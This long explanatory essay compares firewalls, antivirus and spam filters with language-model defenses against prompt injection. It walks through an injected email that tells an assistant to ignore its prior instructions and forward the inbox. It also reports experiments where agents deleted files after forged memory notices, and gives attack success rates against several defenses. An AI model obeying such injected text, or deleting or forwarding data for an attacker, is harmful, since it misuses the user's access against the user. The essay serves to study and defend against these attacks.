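# Why the security-filter analogy breaks when one language model is both defense and target

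## How do security filters and language models each decide what to let through?

A security filter, such as a firewall, antivirus scanner or spam filter, inspects traffic, files or messages bound for another system and blocks some of them. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, face a related problem when developers connect them to email, a web browser or a command line. A model with such tools is an agent, meaning that its output causes actions. It also reads a lot of text that neither its developer nor its user wrote, and some of that text may contain an attacker's instructions. One defense is to train the model to rank the sources of its instructions and disregard a lower-ranked source when it contradicts a higher-ranked one.

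Like a firewall or a spam filter, a language model used as a defense examines incoming material and holds part of it back. But a firewall examines traffic on behalf of another machine, whereas a language model examines text that it is also about to act on. This difference affects how often the defense fails, what an attacker gains when it does, and which further checks are worth adding.

### Firewalls, antivirus scanners and spam filters

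Firewalls control traffic between networks or individual computers with different security requirements. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes several generations of firewall. The simplest, the packet filter, checks only a packet's source and destination addresses, its protocol and port numbers, and whether it is entering or leaving the network. A stateful firewall also keeps a table of open connections, and it lets through a packet marked as part of an established connection only if the table lists that connection. Application firewalls also inspect the content of the traffic. They can detect a forbidden type of email attachment, or a username a thousand characters long, which is probably an attack on the receiving program.

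A network firewall normally sits at the edge of the network, where outside traffic must pass through it. It checks the traffic against a policy that an administrator wrote beforehand, then passes it, blocks it or passes it in altered form. Scarfone and Hoffman recommend blocking whatever the policy does not expressly permit. Blocked traffic never reaches the machine behind the firewall. The firewall cannot inspect encrypted content, so the administrator has to decide in advance whether to let it through uninspected.

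An antivirus scanner inspects files and running programs. It usually runs on the computer it protects and connects to the operating system so it can examine a file when somebody downloads or opens it, though organizations also run scanners on mail servers and at the network edge. The scanner compares the file with signatures, which are byte patterns from known malicious programs, and looks for suspicious structure or behavior that no signature covers. If it finds a match, it stops the file from opening and either deletes it or moves it to quarantine, where it cannot run.

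Spam filters work between the outside world and the inbox, typically on the mail provider's servers. They examine the sending server, the sender's address, the links, the attachments and the wording. Many combine fixed rules with a statistical classifier, a program that has learned from many sorted messages which features tend to indicate junk or fraud. The filter usually gives each message a score. Messages with high scores go to the junk folder, and the server may refuse those with very high scores. Users can recover wrongly filtered messages from the junk folder, which is one reason providers can tolerate some classifier errors.

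The firewall policy that Scarfone and Hoffman recommend blocks unknown traffic, whereas antivirus scanners and spam filters mostly let unknown material through unless something about it looks bad. In normal operation, though, the material under inspection only shifts each tool's verdict towards passing or blocking. A spam filter that processes a request for money does not send any, because it has no access to a bank account and no function for answering mail.

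### The reference monitor

Filters check what arrives, but computer security also has a stricter mechanism, the reference monitor, which controls what a program may access while it is running. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the concept for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that some of them might be malicious. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of authorized accesses. The list might allow one user to read a file and another to change it as well.

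Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism. It must be tamperproof, since whoever can alter it can remove the protection. It must run on every access. Any programs that skip the check, he reasoned, become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standards. It must also be small enough for people to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds to certify that it works.

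Anderson then applied this standard to a real system, a Honeywell computer with an operating system called GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended, so the hardware did not check every access. The supervisor could not serve as the checker either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was too large to verify, and testers had already broken into it. Anderson also argued that when a team of testers finds no way into a system, its security is still unknown.

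Network firewalls do not fully meet the reference monitor standard. Scarfone and Hoffman point out that an attack from one internal machine on another often never passes through a firewall. The reference monitor is less useful for describing everyday tools than for defining what a check would need before anyone could rely on it against a determined adversary.

### How an agent's input is put together

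An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of message in that input. The system message comes from the application's developer and contains general instructions, limits and a list of available tools. User messages come from the person using the product. Model outputs are the model's earlier replies, including its tool calls. Tool outputs are what those calls returned, such as search results, file contents or the body of an email.

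The harness joins all of this into one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), with marker tokens to show where each message begins and what kind it is. The language model processes the whole sequence and generates new tokens one at a time. If those tokens form a tool call, the harness executes the call, adds the result to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

The role labels on messages are fairly trustworthy. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models ought to behave, specifies that the application sets each message's role from outside and that the model does not generate it (OpenAI, 2024). An email therefore enters as tool output regardless of what is written in it. Inside the model, however, the label is just a few more tokens in the sequence, and they influence the model's behavior only because of training.

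Wallace and colleagues illustrate the danger with an email assistant that can read, send and forward mail. The user asks to see the latest message, and the harness fetches it. The message contains a proposal to meet at ten and an instruction to the assistant to ignore what it was told before and forward the entire inbox to the sender. The assistant complies. They invented the dialogue and present it as something that could happen in theory, but it has all the parts of a real attack.

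This is a prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that gets a model to follow the attacker's instructions. Wallace and colleagues call an injection direct when the product's user types it in, and indirect when it arrives in material that the model reads while working, as the email does. In the indirect case, the user is often the victim. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness to untrusted text sharing a token stream with instructions. They also insist that in an agent with tools, the problem is authorization. The email's sender has no right to access the inbox, but the assistant does, and the attack uses the assistant's access. Security researchers call a program misused in this way a confused deputy.

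### Training a model to rank its instructions

In April 2024, Wallace and colleagues argued that these attacks succeed because models often give a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. They proposed an instruction hierarchy that ranks system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and finally tool outputs.

Many low-ranking instructions are harmless, such as a user's request that a car-sales chatbot speak Spanish, so a ranking alone is not enough to decide which instructions to follow. The paper therefore has the model follow lower-level instructions that fit the goals and constraints of the higher levels. The model should ignore instructions that oppose the higher levels or are unrelated to them, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed. Ignoring everything below the system message would prevent prompt injection, but it would also badly damage the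 model's ability to do what people ask. Firewall administrators face a similar problem. Attackers have hidden attacks in fragmented packets (packets split up for transmission), but Scarfone and Hoffman advise against blocking all fragments because virtual private networks produce them for legitimate reasons.

The team built its training data in two ways, using context synthesis for harmless instructions and context ignorance for hostile ones. In context synthesis, a language model wrote compound requests, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, and broke each into pieces. The team placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained its model to give the response that the complete request would have produced. In context ignorance, the team trained the model to answer as it would have if it had never seen the lower-level instruction.

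The researchers had to construct that second kind of answer. For closed tasks such as summarizing a text, they temporarily added a system message telling the model to treat any embedded instructions as data. They used GPT-4 to identify and discard cases where the injection still worked, then trained the model on the remaining answers without the extra message. For web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train another model to write injections into search results, rewarding it for confusing the model under attack. They then used the undisturbed answer as the training target.

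In training, the browsing data also treated every instruction that appeared during browsing or tool use as hostile, a simplification that matters for agents. By the paper's own definition, a web page can contain a legitimate instruction, such as one telling the reader where to click for a basketball score. Treating all such instructions as hostile is close to the firewall rule of blocking whatever nobody has permitted. This suits an assistant that only looks things up, but it works less well when the user says "do what Anna asks in her email."

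The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data using supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They compared it with a version that had similar fine-tuning but no hierarchy examples. Robustness rose by up to 63% on the main tests, with the largest gain in resisting attempts to extract the system message. It rose by up to 34% on attack types deliberately left out of training, including attempts to obtain passwords, injections through tools other than the browser, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Scores on general capability tests stayed comparable, but the model did worse on two sets of harmless prompts that the researchers had built to resemble attacks. Describing the hierarchy in the system message alone helped much less than training on it.

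Wallace and colleagues interpret the gains on unseen attacks as a sign that the model had internalized the hierarchy, but the tests also allow a more modest interpretation. The red-teaming model that wrote attacks for the project also wrote the injections in the tool test, so the defended model may have seen similar attacks before, though not through that channel. In the jailbreak tests, the researchers put the hostile text in the system message, which has the highest privilege, so a ranking of sources gives the model no reason to reject it. Improvement on that test suggests that the model had learned, at least in part, to resist text that looks like an attack wherever it appears, which is closer to what a spam classifier does than to a privilege check.

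The tests also did not include an attacker who could study the trained model and adapt to it. Wallace and colleagues thought their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful adversarial attacks. According to figures that Narisetty and colleagues cite, attackers succeeded more often against Claude Opus 4.5, a much later model, when they had more attempts.

OpenAI has kept the principle and made the ranks more detailed. The May 2024 rules already told models to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information by default, according to a passage reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The December 2025 version has root, system, developer and user levels, according to UCSF's guide *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also sets defaults, which rank below the fixed rules and which users or developers can override.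 In an example from OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a user may ask for an insulting roast because the policy against abuse has low authority, but no user or developer can authorize help with making a bomb. OpenAI revised the document again on August 18, 2026, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the ranking.

### Kernel mode and spam classifiers

The comparison with computer security is older than the instruction hierarchy. According to Narisetty and colleagues, when the software developer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, he likened it to SQL injection, in which a database executes part of a user's input as a command. Wallace and colleagues use an analogy, already common by 2024, that treats the language model as an operating system, and they describe the models of the time as executing every instruction in kernel mode. Kernel mode is the processor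 state in which the core of an operating system runs, with access to all memory and devices. Ordinary programs run in a restricted state and must go through the core to reach anything beyond their own memory. On this analogy, an email that steers a model with access to private data is like a stranger's program running with full privileges. Operating systems addressed this problem with levels of privilege, and the instruction hierarchy is meant to do the same for text.

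This comparison describes the flaw well, and Anderson would have recognized it, since much of his complaint about GCOS III was that so much code ran in the supervisor state. It fits the remedy less well. A computer's processor enforces the restricted state, so a forbidden access fails regardless of what the program contains. Hierarchy training makes a model less likely to follow a given piece of text, but no second mechanism stops the action if the model follows it anyway.

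Anderson's requirements show how much security filters and language models differ. An attacker's email doesn't change the model's parameters, but it is an input to the computation that is supposed to reject it, which is hard to reconcile with a tamperproof check. The model is even further from meeting the requirement that the check be small enough to verify. If a few hundred thousand instructions were too many to verify in 1972, there is no hope of verifying a neural network with billions of parameters, which are also much harder to interpret than lines of code.

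In a short passage on system-level safeguards, Wallace and colleagues mention user approval for certain actions, browsers that detect unsafe websites, and spam classifiers that catch phishing, the fraudulent mail that tries to trick people out of passwords or money. They describe these safeguards, which sit outside the model, as complementary to the hierarchy, which works within it, and they expect agents to need more of them. They therefore did not present the hierarchy itself as a kind of firewall.

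Narisetty and colleagues instead call a defense "in-band" if it operates on or inside the model and the channel under attack. This includes both instruction hierarchies and classifiers that scan the input for malicious text. They use "out-of-band" for fixed rules outside the model that determine which actions may go ahead. The distinction is a useful corrective because even a classifier that runs as a separate program in front of the model has to process the attacker's words to recognize an attack.

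### One email, with and without a filter

Suppose the email assistant's user has a mail provider with an ordinary spam filter. When the hostile message arrives at the provider's server, the filter scores it on its sender, links and wording. The filter delivers the message to the inbox if the score is low and moves it to the junk folder if the score is high. An assistant that looks only in the inbox never opens a message in the junk folder.

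The filter will quite likely give the message a low score, because it has no fraudulent link or infected attachment and requests to forward mail are common in office email. A filter trained on junk and fraud aimed at people has little basis for spotting a sentence aimed at software. To do better, it would have to work out what the sentence will do to the assistant, which requires something close to the assistant's own ability to understand language. Scarfone and Hoffman describe an older form of this problem. Organizations had largely stopped using inbound proxy servers, which screen traffic by standing in for the real server, because a proxy must mimic the server's capabilities, and this is nearly impossible when the server has many features.

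Even so, the filter's mistake only puts one more message in an inbox. The filter processed the instruction to forward everything but could not have carried it out, because it can only score a message and assign it to a folder. The assistant also has to fail before any mail leaves the account.

Without the filter, the assistant relies on self-enforcement, in which the model applies the instruction hierarchy to the text it processes and nothing outside it checks the result. When the user asks for the latest message, the model generates a call to the reading function. The harness fetches the email, labels it as tool output and adds it to the sequence after the developer's instructions and the user's request. If the training works, the model then generates the same tokens it would have if the email had ended with the proposal to meet, and tells the user about a meeting at ten. The email doesn't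 go into a junk folder, and the user may never find out that it contained an attack.

If the training fails, the model's next tokens are a call to the forwarding function. There is no earlier verdict to inspect or appeal, because the model's judgment of the email and its response are the same output. The harness receives a correctly formed request from the model, whose requests it is built to carry out, and starts forwarding the inbox.

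## Why can a model be talked out of its own rules?

When the harness forwards the inbox to a stranger, every component is working normally. The mail server accepts the request because the assistant has permission to forward mail. The fault is that the assistant used this permission to serve someone else's purpose instead of its user's. *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Norm Hardy, describes an ordinary program that failed in much the same way.

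### Hardy's compiler

Hardy says the story is nearly true, with some inessential details changed. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff had also altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file in SYSX. So that it could write there, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

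SYSX also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system checked that the compiler had the license to write in SYSX, then opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects each one. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when programmers wrote the code, and some users might have a legitimate claim to write there. It could refuse the name BILL, but somebody would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared in the directory. The code was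 correct until the staff granted the license, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "served two masters". It had the user's authority to write the debugging output and its own authority to write the statistics, but it could not tell the operating system which one to apply. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, so that a request to open BILL on the user's authority would fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and the company's systems also controlled access to things other than files.

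### Ambient authority and capabilities

The compiler's license is an example of ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that its user exercises but does not select. The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where each door opens only for certain people. Unix file permissions work this way. A program requests a file by name, and the system grants or refuses the request based on who is running the program. The program never specifies which of its permissions it is using.

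Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, receive another from the user for the debugging output, and use the matching one for each write. A user with no right to write to BILL can't give the compiler a capability for it, so knowing the file's name no longer helps and nobody has to remember to write a rule protecting it.

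Miller and colleagues don't claim that this prevents all misuse. A program that has to select its authority can keep one key for billing and another for debugging, but it is still open to misuse if it tries every key until one works. Tying the name of a resource to the right to use it goes further, by ruling out the common case in which a malicious party names a resource it has no right to use. No security model can prevent people from writing bad programs, however, and the program must still use each authority for its intended purpose.

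### The email assistant as a deputy

In the email attack, the assistant takes the place of the compiler, and the sender that of the user who typed BILL. The assistant's access to the mailbox corresponds to the home files license, because the account's owner granted it for some purposes but the assistant can use it for any. The inbox corresponds to the billing file. The mail server, like the operating system, checks whether the assistant has permission to act and correctly finds that it does.

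In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) fully accept this match and call indirect prompt injection a confused deputy in the original sense. They studied coding agents, which by default run whatever the model outputs with the full authority of the person who started them, whether the output answers that person's request or a sentence on a web page. This is ambient authority, and it is much broader than a license to write in one directory.

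The mapping explains well what the attacker gains, but it explains less well how the attack works. Hardy's compiler had a slot for a filename, and it handled the one the user put there like any other. An email has no slot for commands to the assistant. For the attack to work, the model has to interpret a passage of prose as a request, treat the request as coming from somebody entitled to make it, and produce the matching tool call. The model does all of this in one computation over the same tokens, so the sender's words can influence every part of it. Unlike a filename, an email can also include reasons to comply, such as a claim that the matter is urgent or that the user has already agreed.

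The billing failure is also easier to diagnose than the model's. The name BILL would have overwritten the billing file every time, and a programmer could find the cause by reading the code and confirm that a repair had worked. The same email may work against a model once and fail the next time, and no line of code is responsible when it works.

Capabilities help less here for the same reason. An assistant that holds only the right to read one message cannot forward the inbox, whatever the message contains. But suppose the user asks it to read a supplier's email and send the relevant correspondence to an accountant. The assistant now needs the rights to read and to forward, and the model decides which correspondence is relevant after reading the supplier's text. The model, which the attacker is addressing, must now keep track of what each authority is for, as Miller and colleagues require.

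The independent researcher Jun Wen Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, found this limit in a file-deletion test. A check outside the model blocked every deletion of files that the agent's token didn't cover. But when the agent held a valid token, it deleted files within the token's scope in 31 of 42 misuse attempts.

### Commands and data on one line

Telephone companies once had a similar problem, which the security expert Bruce Schneier describes in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, May 2024). In the 1960s, AT&T's switches took their commands as tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. Anyone who could produce the right tone at a pay phone could call for free, and a phone hacker named John Draper noticed that a toy whistle from a cereal box would work. AT&T changed the tones, made them more complicated or tried to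 keep them secret, which dealt with particular tricks but left the general weakness in place. In the 1980s, Signaling System 7 fixed the weakness by sending commands on a separate channel, so tones from a caller no longer had any effect on the switch.

Schneier argues that nobody can currently split a language model in the same way, because developers want the input to change what the model does. He expects piecemeal defenses like AT&T's early ones, although he predicts that a researcher will someday find a way to separate the two paths. Separating them is harder for models than it was for telephones. AT&T lost nothing by ignoring the voice line, because a switch can connect a call without understanding the conversation, but an assistant has to work out what an email is asking for even to summarize it.

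In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, its technical director for platforms research, objects to the database comparison that was current when Willison named the attack. SQL injection has a proper fix, the parameterized query, in which the programmer passes the command and the user's input to the database separately. The database engine then never interprets the input as a command, whatever it contains, because it handles commands and stored values differently. He argues that a language model has no such difference to enforce, since all it ever does with text is predict the next token.

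David C therefore describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make attacks rarer and less damaging. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. He also warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether.

He is more cautious about whether the problem is permanent, writing that it is very possible nobody will ever fully mitigate it. His premise supports that caution better than it would support a claim of impossibility. "Predicts the next token" describes what a model produces, and a model could in principle make predictions that always respected where each piece of text came from. The standard design does nothing to guarantee this, whereas the design of a database engine does. Experiments are needed to find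 out whether training or a different design could come close.

### The three requirements applied

Li and colleagues base the objection on Anderson's three requirements for a security check: it must run on every access, resist tampering and be simple enough to verify. They apply these requirements to rules in the system message, special markings around untrusted text, and the instruction hierarchy. An attacker can bypass all three defenses because the model may not follow them. The defenses also share an input with the attacker's text, which may override them, and they depend on a neural network that nobody can verify.

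Li and colleagues write that these defenses fail all three requirements "by construction", but their summary table gives the instruction hierarchy partial credit for being hard to bypass. The table seems more accurate, because a trained tendency is part of the model's parameters and affects every prediction, while a rule in the system message is only one more piece of text. Other influences on a prediction may still outweigh that tendency, so the hierarchy deserves no more than partial credit.

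This verdict is an argument about where the check sits, and Li and colleagues report no attack success rates. They ran experiments on three coding agents to find where the software around the model enforces its limits, and they left the model's own properties out of scope. Anderson's standard is also all or nothing. A model that gave way to one attack in a million would fail the tamperproof requirement, and so would one that gave way to every attack, although the difference matters a great deal to anyone deploying them. The audit establishes that self-enforcement cannot offer the kind of assurance Anderson wanted, but testing is needed to find out how often it fails.

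### What role markers and training add

A defender of self-enforcement can reply that role markers divide the input by source. The harness can strip any imitation of these markers from untrusted text before the model reads it. The gains that Wallace and colleagues measured suggest that training makes the markers affect the model's behavior. Some part of the computation must be responding to the source of a passage, or to features that usually accompany the source.

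*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how models internally represent the source of a text, and found that the representation depended more on how the text sounded than on its role marker.

Leong looked for the markers inside four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using probes. These are simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from the numbers a model computes while processing it. Leong used the probes to identify whether a passage carried the marker for a system message, a user message, a retrieved document or a memory record. Their accuracy was between 97.5% and 100%, where guessing would give 25%. When Leong removed the markers, accuracy fell to chance. Information about the labels therefore does reach the model's internal computations, contrary to what one might conclude from a strong reading of the "only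 next tokens" argument.

However, the probes were already close to perfect at the model's earliest layer, which suggests that much of what they detected was formatting rather than the meaning of the source labels. Leong then ran a stricter test on two of the models, keeping the markers and the position of the text constant or balanced while varying the source named in the wording. The probes again scored well, but they also perfectly separated two phrasings that named the same source, so they may have been detecting the phrasing. Probes trained on first-person instructions did not generalize to third-person ones, or the reverse. The result at the earliest layer also exceeded a limit that Leong had set in advance for halting the test, and Leong does not treat the result as evidence either way on whether the models represent sources in any abstract sense.

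Leong also found no evidence that the markers govern what a model does. In seven open-weight models, Leong altered the internal numbers along the direction associated with the source and checked whether the output still mentioned the deletion tool. The result did not change in any of the 1,895 trials. This is only weak evidence that the markers have no effect, because a refusal that named the tool counted as a mention, and for five of the seven models Leong could not show that the technique could change behavior at all. The markers may still influence the model's actions in a way the experiment missed.

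Another of Leong's experiments recorded both whether models expressed suspicion of a request and whether they acted on it. Ten models received a forged administrative notice, stored in the agent's memory, that called for deleting files. The system message did not forbid deletion, and Leong instructed the models to examine the record before they went on. With one version of that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini expressed suspicion in 141 of 150 trials and deleted the files in 6. A longer version also asked whether the claims looked authentic or fabricated, and ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's task. In all 150 trials with this version, the model deleted the files without expressing suspicion.

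Seven of the ten models deleted nothing under either version, so the weakness is not universal. The tester, not an attacker, also wrote the text that changed, and the two versions differed in several ways at once. Still, across all ten models, only 25 of 509 deletions came with stated suspicion, as judged by two other models, so the models seldom recognized a forgery and then deleted anyway. In GPT-4.1-mini, the verdict and the action changed together when the surrounding text changed, as one would expect if a single computation produces both.

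### Building the separation into the model

Several research groups have tried to give models the separation between instructions and data that David C finds missing. StruQ, an early method, fine-tunes a model on a mixture of clean inputs and inputs that contain an injected instruction. It also removes the reserved marker tokens from the data. According to *SecAlign* (2024), which presents a successor, StruQ stopped simple attacks but remained vulnerable to attackers who used an algorithm to search for text that worked. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers, one that follows the user and one that follows the injection, and teaches it to prefer the first. Optimized attacks succeeded against undefended models 89% and 97% of the time, and SecAlign reduced the success rates of the strongest attacks to 1% and 8%.

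Those figures did not hold up well. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that they rested mainly on a single injected instruction. Its own tests of optimized attacks gave markedly different results for both methods. When the evaluators also adapted the attack to the defenses, its success score on one benchmark rose by about another 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

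StruQ and SecAlign change a model's parameters but not its design, so a word in an email enters the model in the same form as that word in the system message. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) made the form depend on whether a token belongs to an instruction or to data. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. ASIDE keeps the usual embedding for instruction tokens and rotates it by 90 degrees for data tokens, turning each pair of numbers (*a*, *b*) into (−*b*, *a*). The surrounding system determines which tokens are data, so nothing written in an email can give its words the unrotated form. The team then fine-tuned the models on ordinary tasks, without examples of attacks.

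Zverev and colleagues measured separation by placing an unrelated instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first position and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the same models with ordinary embeddings. Its effect on attacks was less consistent. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45% to 36% on another, but did not change on one of the direct-injection tests.

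The team also ran the kind of causal test that was inconclusive for Leong. When they gave the injected words the embeddings of instructions and changed nothing else, the model carried out the injection almost twice as often. In this design, the marking influences the action but doesn't fully determine it, since some injections still worked with the data embeddings in place. All of these tests used single exchanges, with no series of tool calls.

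The newest of these designs acts at a later stage, on attention, the process by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weighting. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, label each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the formatting, and train a set of gates for each head. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the head's attention to one kind of token. If *s*ⱼ is the head's score for token *j* and *g*ⱼ is the gate that applies to it, the token's share of the attention is

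*g*ⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ) / Σₖ *g*ₖ exp(*s*ₖ).

Suppose an attention head splits its attention equally between the user's request and an injected command. With a gate of 1 on the request and 0.1 on the command, the request gets 91% of the attention and the command gets 9%. Other heads can still attend to the untrusted text normally, so the model can summarize it. For Llama-3.3-70B, the method trains only 46,080 parameters, while SecAlign trains 349 million.

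Shilov and colleagues tested the gates against language models trained by trial and error to write injections for a particular target. The table gives the highest attack success rate that any of these attackers reached. It also gives scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with five worked examples in the prompt.

| Defense | Attack success, GPT-OSS-20B | Attack success, Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU-Pro, GPT-OSS-20B | MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.3-70B |
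|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 99% | 68% | 56% |
| SecAlign | 85% | 82% | 59% | 16% |
| Attention gates | 10% | 1% | 67% | 55% |

The benchmark's original, fixed attacks succeeded 0% of the time against all three versions of GPT-OSS-20B, including the undefended one, so a test with those attacks alone would have shown no difference between the versions.

The low figures for the gates need some caution, because a better method of training the attacker might do more damage. The attacker trained directly against the gated GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 3.2% of its training attempts, which gave it little to learn from, and the 10% figure came from an attacker trained on the SecAlign version. The team also developed an attack specifically against the gates, with full access to the model's internals. It reached a 50% success rate on the gated GPT-OSS-20B, using roughly three times the compute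 needed to do the same to the undefended model. Making an attack require that much more compute is useful, but it is much weaker protection than a parameterized query gives a database.

ASIDE completed only 10% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, because it often failed to produce usable tool calls. The team that reported this includes three of ASIDE's developers, so rivalry is unlikely to explain the low score.

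All these methods need something outside the model to specify which text is data. They therefore have the same problem as hierarchy training, because tool outputs may legitimately contain instructions, as *RAISED* (2026), a paper on training agents to resist injection, also notes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, to be solved "if attainable", and observes that a more nuanced policy would have to find the instructions inside the data and decide which to follow. Strict separation would block the user's request to do what Anna's email asks. If the separation is relaxed for that one message, the model has to decide which of the email's requests the user meant to approve, and an attacker who can write in Anna's name can include arguments to sway that decision too.

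## Are firewalls and antivirus really separate from what they protect?

If a spam filter's own code works properly, misjudging a message can't make it forward anyone's inbox. But filters have to read whatever an attacker sends them, and some have more authority over a computer than its user does. Attackers and researchers have taken over antivirus scanners and firewalls, sometimes through the file the product was inspecting. Any contrast with language models has to allow for such takeovers.

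### Flaws in antivirus engines

Tavis Ormandy (2016), a researcher on Google's Project Zero security team, reported several critical flaws in the scanning engine that Symantec used in its business and Norton consumer products. One was in the code for handling packed programs. Packers compress a program, which changes its bytes, so a scanner has to unpack it before searching for malicious code. Symantec's unpacker relied on sizes stated in the file, and if those sizes were inconsistent, it wrote more data into a block of memory than the block could hold. An attacker can use this kind of error, called a buffer overflow, to make a program run the attacker's code.

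Symantec ran the unpacker in the kernel on Windows and as root, the account with full control of the machine, on Mac and Linux. The scanner also intercepted every file operation, so an attacker only had to email the file, even if the recipient never opened it. Ormandy warned that such an attack could spread from machine to machine on its own, and said administrators should weigh this risk before installing antivirus. His team had described similar flaws in products from Comodo, ESET, Kaspersky and FireEye.

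Symantec fixed the flaws quickly, though administrators had to update some products by hand. Ormandy recommended that vendors run such code in a sandbox, a restricted environment where a hijacked process can do little damage.

In May 2017, Ormandy and his colleague Natalie Silvanovich found a flaw (CVE-2017-0290) in Microsoft's Malware Protection Engine, the scanner inside Windows Defender and several other products. The engine's NScript component evaluated any file or network activity that looked like JavaScript. CERT-EU's *Critical Microsoft Scripting Engine Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2017) describes NScript as a highly privileged interpreter that ran untrusted code without a sandbox. A specially made file could corrupt the engine's memory during a scan. According to Microsoft (2017), the attacker could then act as LocalSystem, an account with control of the whole machine, and install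 programs, delete data or create new accounts.

The researchers found the flaw on a Saturday, and Microsoft released a fix the following Monday. The engine normally updates itself, so most customers would receive the new version within 48 hours. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers when it first published its advisory.

This flaw is unusually close to a language model's situation, because NScript was supposed to process the attacker's text as instructions. Running a suspicious script is one way to find out what it does. But a script can use only the operations that the interpreter's programmers included, and they did not include control of the computer. The attacker needed a mistake in the engine's memory handling to gain that control.

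The same engine had another serious flaw in 2026, and this time attackers were already using it. Microsoft (2026) attributes the flaw to Defender following links to files without properly checking where they lead. Anyone with an ordinary account on the computer could use it to gain the same level of control as in 2017. The engine was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it applied its own authority to a file that a less privileged user had chosen. Help Net Security's *Microsoft Defender vulnerabilities exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-41091, CVE-2026-45498)* (2026) reports that US federal agencies had until June 3 to install Microsoft's fixes or stop using the product.

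A related flaw, RedSun, was in Defender's procedure for cleaning up malicious files, according to *Dangerous “RedSun” zero-day vulnerability discovered in Microsoft Defender*. An attacker may therefore be able to misuse a scanner's authority to move and delete files even when the scanner correctly identifies a malicious file.

### Login pages and remote access on firewalls

Palo Alto Networks' *CVE-2024-3400 PAN-OS* describes a flaw in PAN-OS, the operating system on the company's firewalls. The flaw was in GlobalProtect, a feature that lets employees connect to the network from outside. An attacker with no account could get the firewall to run part of their input as a command with root privileges. This was command injection, a relative of SQL injection, and it resembles prompt injection because a stranger's data became an instruction.

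However, the company repaired the flaw by releasing corrected versions between April 14 and April 18, 2024, which is very different from retraining a model. It said these versions completely prevented the initial attack, and it offered a special factory reset to customers who feared that an intruder had left something behind. Some customers could also block the attack with signatures in the firewall's own traffic inspection, so one part of the device filtered traffic for another.

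In 2026, intruders exploited a buffer overflow in the portal that PAN-OS, Palo Alto Networks' firewall software, uses to identify unknown users. *State-sponsored hackers likely behind zero-day attacks on Palo Alto firewalls* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports the company's reconstruction of the intrusion. The first attempts, on April 9, failed. About a week later the intruders ran their own code on a firewall, and four days after that they used its service account to explore Active Directory, the central record of an organization's users and computers. On April 29 they flooded that firewall with login traffic so that a second one would take over, then broke into the second one through the same flaw.

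Palo Alto Networks had no patch ready when it confirmed the attacks in early May. Help Net Security's *Root-level RCE vulnerability in Palo Alto firewalls exploited (CVE-2026-0300)* (2026) lists expected release dates of around May 13 for some versions and May 28 for others. Until then, customers could turn the portal off or restrict it to trusted parts of the network.

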